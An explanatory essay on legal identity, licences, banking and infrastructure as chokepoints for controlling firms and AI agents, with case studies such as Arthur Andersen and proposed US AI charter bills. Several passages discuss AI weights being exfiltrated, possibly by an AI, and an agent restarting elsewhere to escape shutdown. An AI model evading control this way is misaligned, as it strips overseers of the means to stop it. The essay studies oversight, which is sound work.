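# Legal identity, banking and infrastructure as means of controlling firms and AI agents

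## What makes something a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is something whose withdrawal stops or cripples whoever depends on it. Large companies pursue goals for decades, command more money and skill than any individual, and often fight attempts to correct them. A government can still disable one by cancelling its registration, withdrawing its licences, ordering banks to close its accounts or asking a court to seize its property. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest audit firms in the world, did not survive a criminal prosecution in 2002. Measures like these work because few other parties can supply what the company loses.

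AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, need processors, a cloud account and someone who pays the bills. People debating AI risk already use companies as a comparison. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argued that companies' track record is a reason to doubt the basic case for expecting catastrophe from superhuman AI. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. The difference between companies and governments also matters for control, because a state can cancel a company's registration but no higher authority registers the United States. Whether an AI agent is more like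 a company or a government in this respect depends on what it needs to keep running and who controls those things.

### Legal persons

A legal person is a human or other entity that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans are legal persons from birth. A company becomes one when its founders file papers with a registry. This replaced the older practice of a monarch or parliament granting each company a charter. The filing gives the company a legal identity, which is a registered name and number that registries, banks and courts use to recognise it.

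Without legal recognition, there is no company. Its warehouse, lorries and staff are physical, but the lorries belong to the company rather than its founder only because the law treats the company as a separate owner. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe firms as fictional entities created by corporate law. They add that a firm must register with a state to sue and be sued in that state's courts, and that others would hesitate to sign contracts with an unregistered firm. Dissolution, the legal ending of a company, is therefore a more fundamental sanction than any fine. The lorries still work, but the company may do nothing except settle its affairs.

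### What an AI agent runs on

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware. With enough compute (processors and time on them), one file can support thousands of running copies, or instances, at once. The operator is the person or firm that runs an agent and holds the accounts it uses, such as the cloud account and the payment card.

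Control over an AI model depends largely on where its weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a contracted provider controls, so the operator can send requests and receive answers but has no access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, as Hadfield and Koh note, modify them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. A hosted model can also leave its developer's control through exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of its weights by people or by an AI.

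Unlike a company, an AI instance does not need legal recognition to exist. It runs as long as the hardware runs, and a court order affects it only when a person or firm that holds the hardware, the model file or the accounts acts on the order.

### Gatekeepers and hubs

Lawyers have studied this kind of indirect control for decades. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. In this sense, a gatekeeper is any private party, such as an auditor, bank or cloud provider, whose refusal can block someone else's conduct. If an auditor refuses to sign false accounts, the share sale that relied on them may never take place, and no prosecutor has to find the fraudsters afterwards.

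*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four criteria for when the law should enlist gatekeepers. First, the misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoers' preferences and market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, which a control can cause even when it works. For example, a bank that closes every account in a suspect trade may well stop the culprit but also ruin many honest firms.

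Political scientists came to a similar idea by studying sanctions. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that banks, websites and suppliers tend to connect to whichever intermediary already has the most connections, so that over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic in global networks. Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

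### Five conditions

Put together, the two bodies of work yield a test with five parts. A chokepoint works as a control only if all five hold.

1. Dependence: the target needs the thing in order to carry on.
2. Few substitutes: the target cannot easily get it elsewhere.
3. Identification: the holder can tell which customer is the target.
4. Willingness: the holder wants to act, or someone can compel it to.
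5. No quick return: the target cannot soon come back in another guise.

Dependence is strongest where the target needs a continuous supply. A cloud provider, for example, sells time on its processors and can stop at any moment. A supplier who has handed over a copy of a file, however, cannot withdraw it. A customer who has bought processors outright is closer to the position of someone who has the file, but still needs electricity and eventually replacements. Dependence on a bank account falls between that of renting processors and having a file, since a firm with cash can trade for a while without an account.

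Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around the honest gatekeepers. Suppose each of twenty banks independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing a suspect customer. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the customer has nearly a two-in-three chance of opening an account somewhere. With only three banks, that chance drops to 14 per cent. The number of banks matters less if they refuse the same customers. A law that requires every bank to turn away anyone on a shared list can make twenty banks almost as hard to get around as one.

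Scholars disagree about how long a hub stays without rivals. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided with time. Farrell and Newman argue that the reverse happens because each new member has a reason to join the network everyone else already uses. SWIFT's growth fits their view. But they claim only that hubs are stable in the short to medium term, and they exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, where a hub may never form. Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to build a way round it. In an example from Farrell and Newman, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

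States have put a great deal of effort into identifying people. Hadfield and Koh trace this back to the fourth century BCE, when the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population to tax and conscript them. Banks must now establish who a customer is before serving them, a duty known as KYC ("know your customer"). AI agents have no comparable system of registration, according to the same survey. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Traceable Identity" and "Interruptibility" as separate principles among its ten for agents. This division is sensible, because people who are able to switch agents off also need to know which one to switch off.

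The difficulty of identification also depends on what the gatekeeper has to find out. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct, and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A bank can check a name against a list far more easily than it can judge whether a customer's invoices are genuine. The law can also discourage gatekeepers from checking. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe leniently over a defamatory newsletter because the court wrongly believed that CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held a rival service, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a publisher because it did screen its message boards. Congress later overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute, but until then cautious services had good reason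 not to screen at all.

The theory of gatekeepers has run into the most trouble over their willingness to act. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists the known flaws: gatekeepers are paid by the clients they are supposed to police, they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and when several work on a large deal, they may leave gaps between their checks. He examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers would report their suspicions to a regulator and gain immunity in return. If courts read the immunity narrowly, reporting adds a burden to gatekeepers' existing duties. If they read it broadly, an underwriter who has filed a report has less reason to keep checking. Tuch still supports the proposal, which seems fair given how weak the existing incentives are.

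A state can compel a reluctant holder of a chokepoint to act if it has both jurisdiction over the holder and the legal machinery to give the order. Farrell and Newman show that a state can have one without the other. In their account, the United States could use financial messaging both to watch others and to exclude them, so long as its European allies agreed. It could watch the internet without its allies' consent because so many of the hubs are American, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

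The fifth condition concerns time, because a control achieves little if an authority needs six months to shut a business down and the owner needs a week to open the next one. A shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business, is cheap to set up and is often used to hide who is behind it. A genuine firm returns more slowly because a new registration does not bring back its customers, licences or credit. Software faces fewer such obstacles. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but in Zittrain's judgement the decision had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software. The newest versions often had no central service to shut down. If someone has copied an AI agent's weights, the agent could likewise start again wherever there is hardware to run it. Preventing a return also depends on identification,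 because a bank can turn away a known fraudster only if it recognises him behind a new company name.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and recovery

A control that meets all five conditions can still succeed at deterrence, incapacitation or recovery and fail at another of the three. Deterrence means the threat changes the target's conduct. Incapacitation means the target can no longer act. Recovery means a court or regulator seizes assets and pays the victims.

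Marlow Trading, an invented company, imports electric heaters and has £2 million in the bank. Its director could save money by forging the safety certificates. If she pays for real tests because she knows the bank would close a forger's account, the control has deterred her without being used. If she forges the certificates and some of the heaters catch fire, the bank freezes the account, Marlow cannot pay its suppliers, and the imports stop. This incapacitation works even if the threat never worried her. Recovery follows when a court takes the £2 million and divides it among the householders whose kitchens burned. If she had moved the money abroad before the freeze, the freeze might still have stopped the imports, but the householders would have received nothing.

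Recovery and much of deterrence depend on the target having assets within reach. Kraakman explains in his survey of the economics of liability that people who lack the wealth to pay damages have too little reason to take care. He also reports an argument by Jennifer Arlen and William Carney that making the firm liable may do little to deter top managers who commit fraud to save their own positions, especially when the firm is probably going bankrupt anyway. Incapacitation doesn't depend on the target's wealth or motives, and although a company can't be imprisoned, taking away its charter or bank account comes close.

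An AI agent without legal personhood owns nothing that a court could take from it. Hadfield and Koh point out that granting agents personhood would require rules for them to hold assets in their own name, within reach of a court. They also stress that nobody can be sure what goal a trained agent is pursuing, so it is hard to say what threat, if any, would change its behaviour. For now, deterrence and recovery therefore have to work through the operator or the developer, who have money and reputations to lose. Incapacitation alone can affect the agent itself, and it lasts only until someone starts another instance elsewhere.

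## How can a state take away a firm's charter or licence?

States dissolve companies all the time, but nearly always over paperwork rather than misconduct. The oldest procedure for misconduct is quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), in which the crown or a state asks a court to make a company prove its right to operate as one. Charles II used it in 1683 to strip the City of London of its charter. Modern statutes have largely replaced it with an ordinary lawsuit for dissolution. A state can also withdraw a licence that the company's trade requires, or refuse to buy from it, without dissolving the company.

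| Route | Who starts it | What they must show | How long it takes | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quo warranto or judicial dissolution (US) | State attorney general | Fraud in obtaining the charter, or serious abuse of it | Often years | On appeal |
| Administrative dissolution or strike-off | The registry | Missing reports, unpaid tax or no sign of business | A few months | Usually, by filing and paying |
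| Public-interest winding-up (Britain) | The business secretary | That closure is "just and equitable" | Months, but a liquidator can take over within days | Rarely |
| Loss of a sector licence | The regulator | Breach of the licence conditions | From a day to several years | On appeal, or by applying again |
| Debarment from public contracts (US) | A government agency | Fraud or another serious fault, on the balance of evidence | Months | It expires, usually within three years |

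### Dissolution for misconduct

New York's company statute lets the attorney general sue to dissolve a company if its founders obtained the charter by fraud, or if the company has exceeded its legal authority or done business in a persistently fraudulent or illegal way. Delaware's statute covers "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Among the states, only the one that chartered a company can dissolve it, and the others can only bar it from doing business within their borders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so a state suit to dissolve either would have to come from Delaware's attorney general, even if all the harm occurred in Texas.

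The best-known case is New York's suit against the North River Sugar Refining Company. In 1887 many of the country's large sugar refiners put their shares in the hands of a single board, which could limit output across the industry. This "Sugar Trust" had no charter of its own to forfeit, so the attorney general sued North River, one of its members, arguing that it had abused its charter by letting the board run the company. A trial judge agreed in 1889, and New York's highest court upheld the ruling in June 1890. Judge Finch wrote that the state was seeking a judgment of "corporate death", which required grave cause and material misconduct. He found both in the company's surrender of its independence, so he did not have to decide whether the trust was an unlawful monopoly.

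New York won the case after about two years, but the win achieved very little. Within a year the trust's owners had reorganised it as a single New Jersey company, American Sugar Refining, which New York's attorney general had no power to dissolve.

The modern attempt failed at an earlier stage. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in New York since 1871. She alleged that its leaders had spent tens of millions of dollars of its money on themselves and their associates. In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would move its registration there. A judge dismissed the filing in May because the NRA had made it to gain an advantage in the New York lawsuit.

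In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claims seeking to dissolve the NRA but let the rest of the case continue. He described the allegations as "a grim story of greed", but wrote that the harm had fallen mainly on the NRA and its members, and that dissolution required harm to the public. He also thought narrower remedies could deal with the misconduct, and worried about the free-speech rights of members who had done nothing wrong. In 2024 a jury found the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, liable for $5.4 million, and Cohen later barred him from paid office at the NRA for ten years. This result seems sensible, but it also means that a large organisation with many innocent members has a strong defence against dissolution, however badly its managers behave.

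Few attorneys general try to revoke a firm's charter. In 1998 a coalition of activists petitioned California's attorney general to revoke the charter of the oil company Unocal, and he refused within days. In 2024 the Associated Press examined almost seventy years of cases under New York's main civil fraud statute and found only about a dozen in which a court had shut a business down.

### Strike-offs and public-interest cases

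Registries dissolve far more companies than judges do. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that most American states follow at least in part, a state can dissolve a company that is 60 days late in paying its taxes or filing its annual report. A state official sends the company a notice, waits another 60 days and then signs a certificate of dissolution. Companies House, the British registry, writes twice to a company that seems inactive, publishes a notice and strikes the company off about two months later. Anything the company still owns, including the money in its bank account, then passes to the Crown.

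Owners can usually reverse an administrative dissolution. In Britain they have six years to apply, and once they have filed the missing documents and paid what they owe, the law treats the company as if it had never ceased to exist. Administrative dissolution therefore works against neglected companies but does little to stop a determined owner, who can have the company restored. It also doesn't reach a fraudster who files reports on time, because the registry then has no reason to act.

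Companies House removes more than half a million companies in a typical year from a register of over five million. Most have stopped trading or asked to close. British courts usually wind up fewer than a hundred companies a year in the public interest, which is less than one for every 5,000 removals.

Those cases start with an inspection. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, can demand a company's records in confidence. Suppose its inspectors find an investment scheme that pays old customers with new customers' money. The business secretary can then ask the High Court to wind the company up, without proving a crime and even if the company can pay its debts. If money is disappearing, the judge can appoint a provisional liquidator before the full hearing, and the directors lose control at once. To keep the directors from opening another company, the secretary can also ask a court to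 ban them from running any company for two to fifteen years.

### What legal death does

Suppose a court winds up Marlow Trading, the invented importer whose heaters caught fire. A liquidator replaces the director, and the company stops trading unless continuing briefly would get a better price for its assets. The liquidator collects the £2 million in the bank and sells the stock and lorries for another £400,000. The liquidator then pays £400,000 for the costs of the liquidation and debts with legal priority, such as some unpaid wages, which leaves £2 million. If the householders are owed £4 million and ordinary suppliers £1 million, both groups get 40 pence for each pound they are owed, and the shareholders get nothing.

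Closing a company does not end every lawsuit against it. During a British winding-up by the court, a householder needs the court's permission to sue Marlow and would normally submit her claim to the liquidator instead. After the company is dissolved, someone with burns can still ask a court to restore it to the register so that she can sue, often because an insurer would pay. Delaware keeps a dissolved company in existence for three years so that it can sue and be sued. These rules stop owners escaping their debts by closing the company.

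The liquidator must raise money for the creditors, which can work against the purpose of closing a dangerous business. Unless another law forbids the sale, Marlow's stock goes to the highest bidder. If an AI developer were liquidated, the weights would be among its most valuable assets.

### Why licences often matter more

A founder in Britain can register a company online in about a day, for £100 or less, without showing that she would run it well. But a new bank can wait up to a year for permission to operate, while regulators examine its finances and its managers. They must approve the senior managers by name. If the regulators later withdraw the permission, the same people would have to apply again under another company's name, with the earlier failure on their record.

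The procedure varies by trade. American bank supervisors can close a failing bank in a day, as California's regulator did with Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, and the bank can challenge the decision in court afterwards. Securities brokers get more protection, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must ordinarily offer a hearing before revoking a broker's registration, and must find that the broker committed a wilful violation and that revocation is in the public interest. Firms that audit listed American companies must register with a separate board, which can revoke the registration after a hearing. The firm can then appeal to the SEC.

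A settlement avoids most of this delay. In May 2024 the SEC accused the audit firm BF Borgers of fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings, and announced on the same day that the firm and its owner had accepted permanent bans from audit work for SEC filings. The SEC did not need to revoke the firm's charter. Similarly, Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 while its partnership still legally existed.

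Regulators use these powers far more often than attorneys general seek dissolution. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority cancelled the permissions of more than 1,200 firms in 2023, although many had only failed to pay fees or submit returns. Regulators are more cautious with large firms, because closing a bank, for example, would also harm the customers who depend on it. When TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in October 2024, its federal regulator limited its size but let it keep its licence.

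Debarment is milder, since the company can still sell to everyone except the government. An American agency sends the contractor a notice, allows it 30 days to respond and then decides whether it is responsible enough to work for the government. The decision applies across federal agencies and can cover named managers and affiliated companies. Agencies issue roughly a thousand debarments a year. The harm to a company depends on how much of its income is public money and how badly the government needs it. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts after Boeing employees obtained a rival's documents. The suspension lasted about twenty months, but the Air Force made exceptions when it wanted to use Boeing's rockets.

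Unlike charters, licences also aren't required in most trades, so a regulator has none to withdraw from firms in those trades.

### The "corporate death penalty" for AI developers

American AI developers need no federal licence to train or sell a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would change that. It would permanently ban systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter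 from the department. This charter would work as a licence, because the company would already exist under state law.

The phrase "corporate death penalty" comes from the bill's sponsors. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that entities "shall be subject to" it but does not define it in its list of penalties. After the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, the trade publication MeriTalk explained the phrase in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

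Later accounts describe the penalty section differently. According to *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, from the Spanish technology site Teknofilo, an offending company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property, so that the government can eliminate the systems and equipment involved. The company could appeal. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, lists the same two penalties. Neither account mentions dissolution, so the "death penalty" appears to mean that a company loses its licence and has property confiscated.

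Forfeiture is probably better for this purpose than ordinary dissolution, which would leave a liquidator looking for someone to buy the weights. Forfeiture would let the government take the weights and make sure nobody runs them, though it would have to find every copy. The department could also order a dangerous model to be taken off the internet. Teknofilo reports that developers would have 30 days to prove they had removed certain prohibited capabilities before the model had to be disabled.

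The bill would also penalise individuals, who could not avoid the penalties by registering a new company. Decision-makers at authorised companies, and people outside those companies, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Other staff at authorised companies would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, with a review process and possible exemptions for whistleblowers.

None of this is law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after Democrats won the two chambers in November's midterm elections. Even with the new majorities, the sponsors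 would have to reintroduce the bill after it lapses at the end of the current Congress in January 2027.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a broader system, the National AI Charter Act, modelled on the supervision of national banks. She had not yet introduced the framework as a bill by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would sign safety certifications each quarter under penalty of perjury, so there would be named people to hold responsible. The government could remove a company's charter for particularly serious misconduct, which Common Dreams, in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*,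 also calls essentially a corporate death penalty. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which firms would need a charter.

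## Why did Arthur Andersen collapse, and why has that rarely been repeated?

Arthur Andersen collapsed because companies stopped wanting its audits while it was on course to lose the right to do them. No court dissolved the firm. In March 2002 the Justice Department announced a single criminal charge against it, which carried a maximum fine of $500,000. By the end of August, Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies and lost most of its staff. Few cases since have ended the same way. Most large companies that American prosecutors have convicted stayed in business, and prosecutors have avoided convicting some of the firms that the most people depend on.

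### From the shredding to the Supreme Court

Companies with shares listed on an American exchange must have an independent accountant audit their annual accounts. In 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of five firms that audited nearly all the large listed companies. It employed 85,000 people in 85 countries, about 28,000 of them in the United States (Ainslie, *Indicting corporations revisited*). One of its biggest clients was Enron, a Houston energy trader, which paid it more than $50 million in 2000 (Landsman 2003, *Death of an Accountant*).

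On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and the SEC opened an inquiry the next day. According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), Andersen's auditors learned of the inquiry on 19 October, and four days later the team that handled Enron began destroying documents on a large scale. They stopped on 9 November, the day after Andersen received an SEC subpoena. Enron went bankrupt in December, and Andersen disclosed the shredding in January.

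The indictment, for obstruction of justice, is dated 7 March 2002, as Brickey notes, but the Justice Department announced it on 14 March. That day, the SEC's chairman predicted in *Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment* (2002) that any effects would be temporary. The SEC kept accepting Andersen's audits, and its *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002) relaxed the filing rules for companies that could not get Andersen's signature or no longer wanted it.

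Many clients left anyway. Almost 800 of 2,300 had dismissed Andersen by the time of the verdict, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Andersen's guilty verdict puts chill on other boardrooms*, and its American workforce had shrunk to 10,000 at most. About two-thirds of the clients had not yet dismissed the firm, but it had lost most of the people who would have done their audits.

Andersen had asked for the earliest possible trial, which began on 6 May. The jurors could convict if they found that one employee had persuaded another to withhold, alter or destroy documents, at least partly to impede an official proceeding. The judge told them they did not have to agree on which employee it was. They still took ten days, which Landsman attributes partly to their reluctance to pass what was in effect a death sentence. They found Andersen guilty on 15 June. According to Hasnas, in *The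 Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, the verdict appears to have rested on an in-house lawyer's advice to alter a memo about Enron, rather than on the shredding.

An SEC rule bars accountants with a felony conviction from practising before the agency, which includes signing the audits that listed companies file. The ban applies even during an appeal, but only once a judge has entered the conviction, and the judge did not sentence Andersen until 16 October. Andersen had withdrawn by then, having told the SEC (2002) on the day of the verdict that it would stop practising before the agency by 31 August.

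Andersen also gave up its state licences. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Agreed Consent Order* ended a licence that the firm and its predecessors had held since 1946. The order took effect no earlier than 16 August and noted that the court had not yet entered a conviction. The board also imposed the largest penalty the law allowed, $1,000.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, because the judge's instructions to the jury were faulty. As Hasnas explains, they allowed the jury to convict without finding that anyone at Andersen knew they were doing wrong, and without connecting the destruction of documents to any particular official proceeding. The ruling did not declare Andersen innocent, and prosecutors could have tried it again, but they dropped the case that November. According to Greenhouse's *Justices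 Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*, the firm had about 200 employees at the time of the ruling, and they were closing down the partnership.

### The causes

Ainslie, who thinks the prosecution was misguided, blames much of the damage on the SEC's rule, because it turned a modest fine into closure and gave prosecutors the power to end a firm. The rule was not entirely automatic, since the SEC could waive it. Brickey reports that Andersen negotiated over a guilty plea with the Justice Department and the SEC, but the Justice Department's deadline passed before Andersen and the SEC had reached a deal.

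Most of the rule's harm to Andersen came before the rule applied. A finance director choosing an auditor in March 2002 had to consider whether Andersen could still sign her company's accounts a year later. If it could not, she would have to find a replacement in a hurry and pay its staff to learn the business. Each client that left made this outcome more likely, so the others had a reason to leave even if they thought Andersen was innocent, much like depositors in a bank run. Andersen's lawyers warned the government of this, arguing that an indictment would punish the firm before any trial.

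But Andersen was already in trouble. Merck and Delta Air Lines had dropped it in early March, before the government announced the charge. Rival firms had also considered a merger but backed out because they feared inheriting its Enron liabilities. An analysis in the Taipei Times at the time of the indictment described those liabilities as incalculable and Andersen's reputation as already in tatters. The prospect of prosecution may also have driven clients and rivals away, since they could see that charges were likely.

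Brickey argues that Andersen's earlier scandals help explain why prosecutors would not settle for another fine. In June 2001 Andersen paid $7 million to settle SEC claims that it had issued false audit reports on Waste Management, a rubbish-disposal company that later had to correct its earnings by $1.43 billion. A court ordered Andersen not to break the securities laws again. Andersen had also paid $110 million to settle with shareholders of Sunbeam, an appliance maker. According to Brickey, Andersen promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended over Waste Management, and that partner devised the document policy at the centre of the Enron case.

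Scandal and liability alone did not usually destroy audit firms. In 1999 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $335 million over its failed audits of Cendant, a travel and property company, and it remained one of the five largest audit firms. Enron was a bigger disaster, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, without the indictment, Andersen would probably have come out of Enron smaller and poorer, perhaps under another firm's name. The indictment probably turned that decline into a rush of clients leaving. The SEC's rule mattered because it gave clients a practical reason to leave before the verdict.

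People also dispute how much of this Andersen brought on itself. Morrison (2004), one of its defenders, argues in *Rush to judgment* that the public condemned it on a theory the facts did not support. Andersen blamed a few employees in Houston, but Brickey replies that the partner who ordered the shredding was part of senior management and that partners in Chicago and London also destroyed records. She adds that the Houston office had no legal identity of its own. Prosecutors could charge individuals, but the only institution they could hold responsible was the whole partnership.

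Accounts of the settlement talks differ as well. Samuel Buell, a former Enron prosecutor, says the government offered to postpone the prosecution without a guilty plea and Andersen refused more than once, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. Brickey writes that Andersen itself proposed a deal of this kind, and that the talks failed because it would not admit wrongdoing as a firm or accept three years of probation. Andersen's trial lawyer later claimed the firm would gladly have taken the terms Merrill Lynch got in 2003, but this is hard to believe because those terms required the bank to accept responsibility for its employees' crimes.

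### What the collapse destroyed

Most parts of Andersen still existed a year later. Its clients moved to other auditors, often the ones that had hired their old audit teams. Its foreign partnerships joined rivals, and the British one went to Deloitte. Ainslie finds that senior staff usually found new jobs, while administrative staff found it much harder to do so. Andersen's former consulting arm was safe because it had split off in 2000 and renamed itself Accenture.

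The Andersen name is now used by a tax practice that a group of former Andersen partners started in 2002. The practice bought the rights to the name in 2014 and listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in December 2025. It gives tax and business advice but does not audit companies in the United States.

Arthur Andersen's collapse destroyed a single organisation that could sign an audit and have investors believe it. The partners lost the money they had invested in it, and many employees who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs. Audit firms are especially easy to destroy because an audit is worth little if nobody trusts the person who signed it. Marlow Trading, the invented heater importer, could still sell its heaters after a conviction if they were cheap and passed inspection.

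It also explains why winning the appeal helped Andersen so little. A court can return a licence or restore a company to a register, but it cannot order 2,300 companies to rehire their old auditor. According to Hasnas, the ruling could at most add the $500,000 fine to the money available for claims against Andersen and weaken some of the remaining lawsuits. The firm collapsed in less than six months and waited almost three years for the reversal. The Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far* objects that the government in effect carried out a death sentence before the appeals had finished. That seems a fair criticism of any control that works quickly and can't be undone. But a slower procedure would have left a firm with Andersen's record signing audits in the meantime.

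### What happens to other convicted companies

After 2002, lawyers and officials often assumed that a conviction would ruin almost any large company. Markoff (2012) first tested this assumption systematically in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Using law professor Brandon Garrett's database of convicted organisations, he found that no publicly traded company in it had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010.

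Markoff's 2012 draft covered 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Thirty-six were still on the same stock exchange and had not merged or changed their names. Another eleven had merged with or sold themselves to other companies on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff judged that other problems were responsible. Andersen was not in the sample because it was a private partnership.

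This is good evidence that a felony conviction does not usually cause a listed company to fail. It is much weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors chose not to convict. Suppose a conviction would ruin ten out of a hundred offenders. If prosecutors recognise nine of the ten and settle with them, they convict 91 companies and only one fails. A researcher who studied those 91 would conclude that convictions are almost harmless. The sample is also fairly small. Even if prosecutors had picked the 51 companies at random, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

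Markoff's draft partly allows for this by recommending that prosecutors settle only where a conviction would threaten the company's core business. A conviction that stopped an audit firm from auditing would do so, but an oil company convicted of polluting a river can usually still sell oil.

Authorities can also keep a conviction away from the core business. When Pfizer settled a case over illegal drug marketing in 2009, a subsidiary pleaded guilty so that Medicare, the public health insurance programme, could keep paying for Pfizer's drugs. In 2015 five large banks pleaded guilty to felonies over the manipulation of currency markets or interest rates, and the SEC waived several restrictions that would normally have followed. These companies survived partly because the government deliberately limited the consequences of the convictions.

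### Why prosecutors hold back

The usual alternative to a conviction is a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors file a charge and put it on hold, often for two or three years. In return, the company admits to the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps its promises. Otherwise, they can take it to trial and use its admissions against it. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors do not file the charge.

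The Justice Department's guidelines direct prosecutors to weigh the harm that charges would do to employees, shareholders and others who had no part in the crime. The guidelines already included this factor in 1999, but later versions put more weight on deferred prosecution agreements as a way to limit the harm. NBC New York quotes a version that advises prosecutors to consider an agreement in such cases, but warns that the "mere existence" of harm to others does not rule out a prosecution. Prosecutors have wide discretion because the guidelines set no level of harm at which they must hold back.

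Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* counted 535 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with companies between 1992 and mid-2019. The Justice Department later brought new criminal cases against 38 of the companies, and gave 24 of them another agreement. Andersen had signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 1996 over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company. According to Brickey, it had destroyed documents in that case too.

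These figures can't show that convictions would have worked better, because they include no comparison group. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of how companies behave after a prosecution, compares DPAs with convictions and finds mixed results. It links DPAs to less crime and accounting misconduct afterwards, but companies with DPAs were more likely to break regulations later than companies that had pleaded guilty. Since prosecutors decide which companies get which treatment, these results may reflect differences between the companies rather than the effects of the agreements.

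Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the punishment matters much. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, says DPAs and generous discounts have produced a system with "more carrots than sticks", in which even record fines seldom move a company's share price. Alexander and Arlen question the common claim that a conviction carries a stigma that a DPA lacks, because a company signing a DPA usually admits publicly to what it did, so customers learn much the same thing from either. If they are right, a conviction deters more than a DPA mainly because of its legal consequences, such as the loss of a licence, which prosecutors most want to avoid with large firms.

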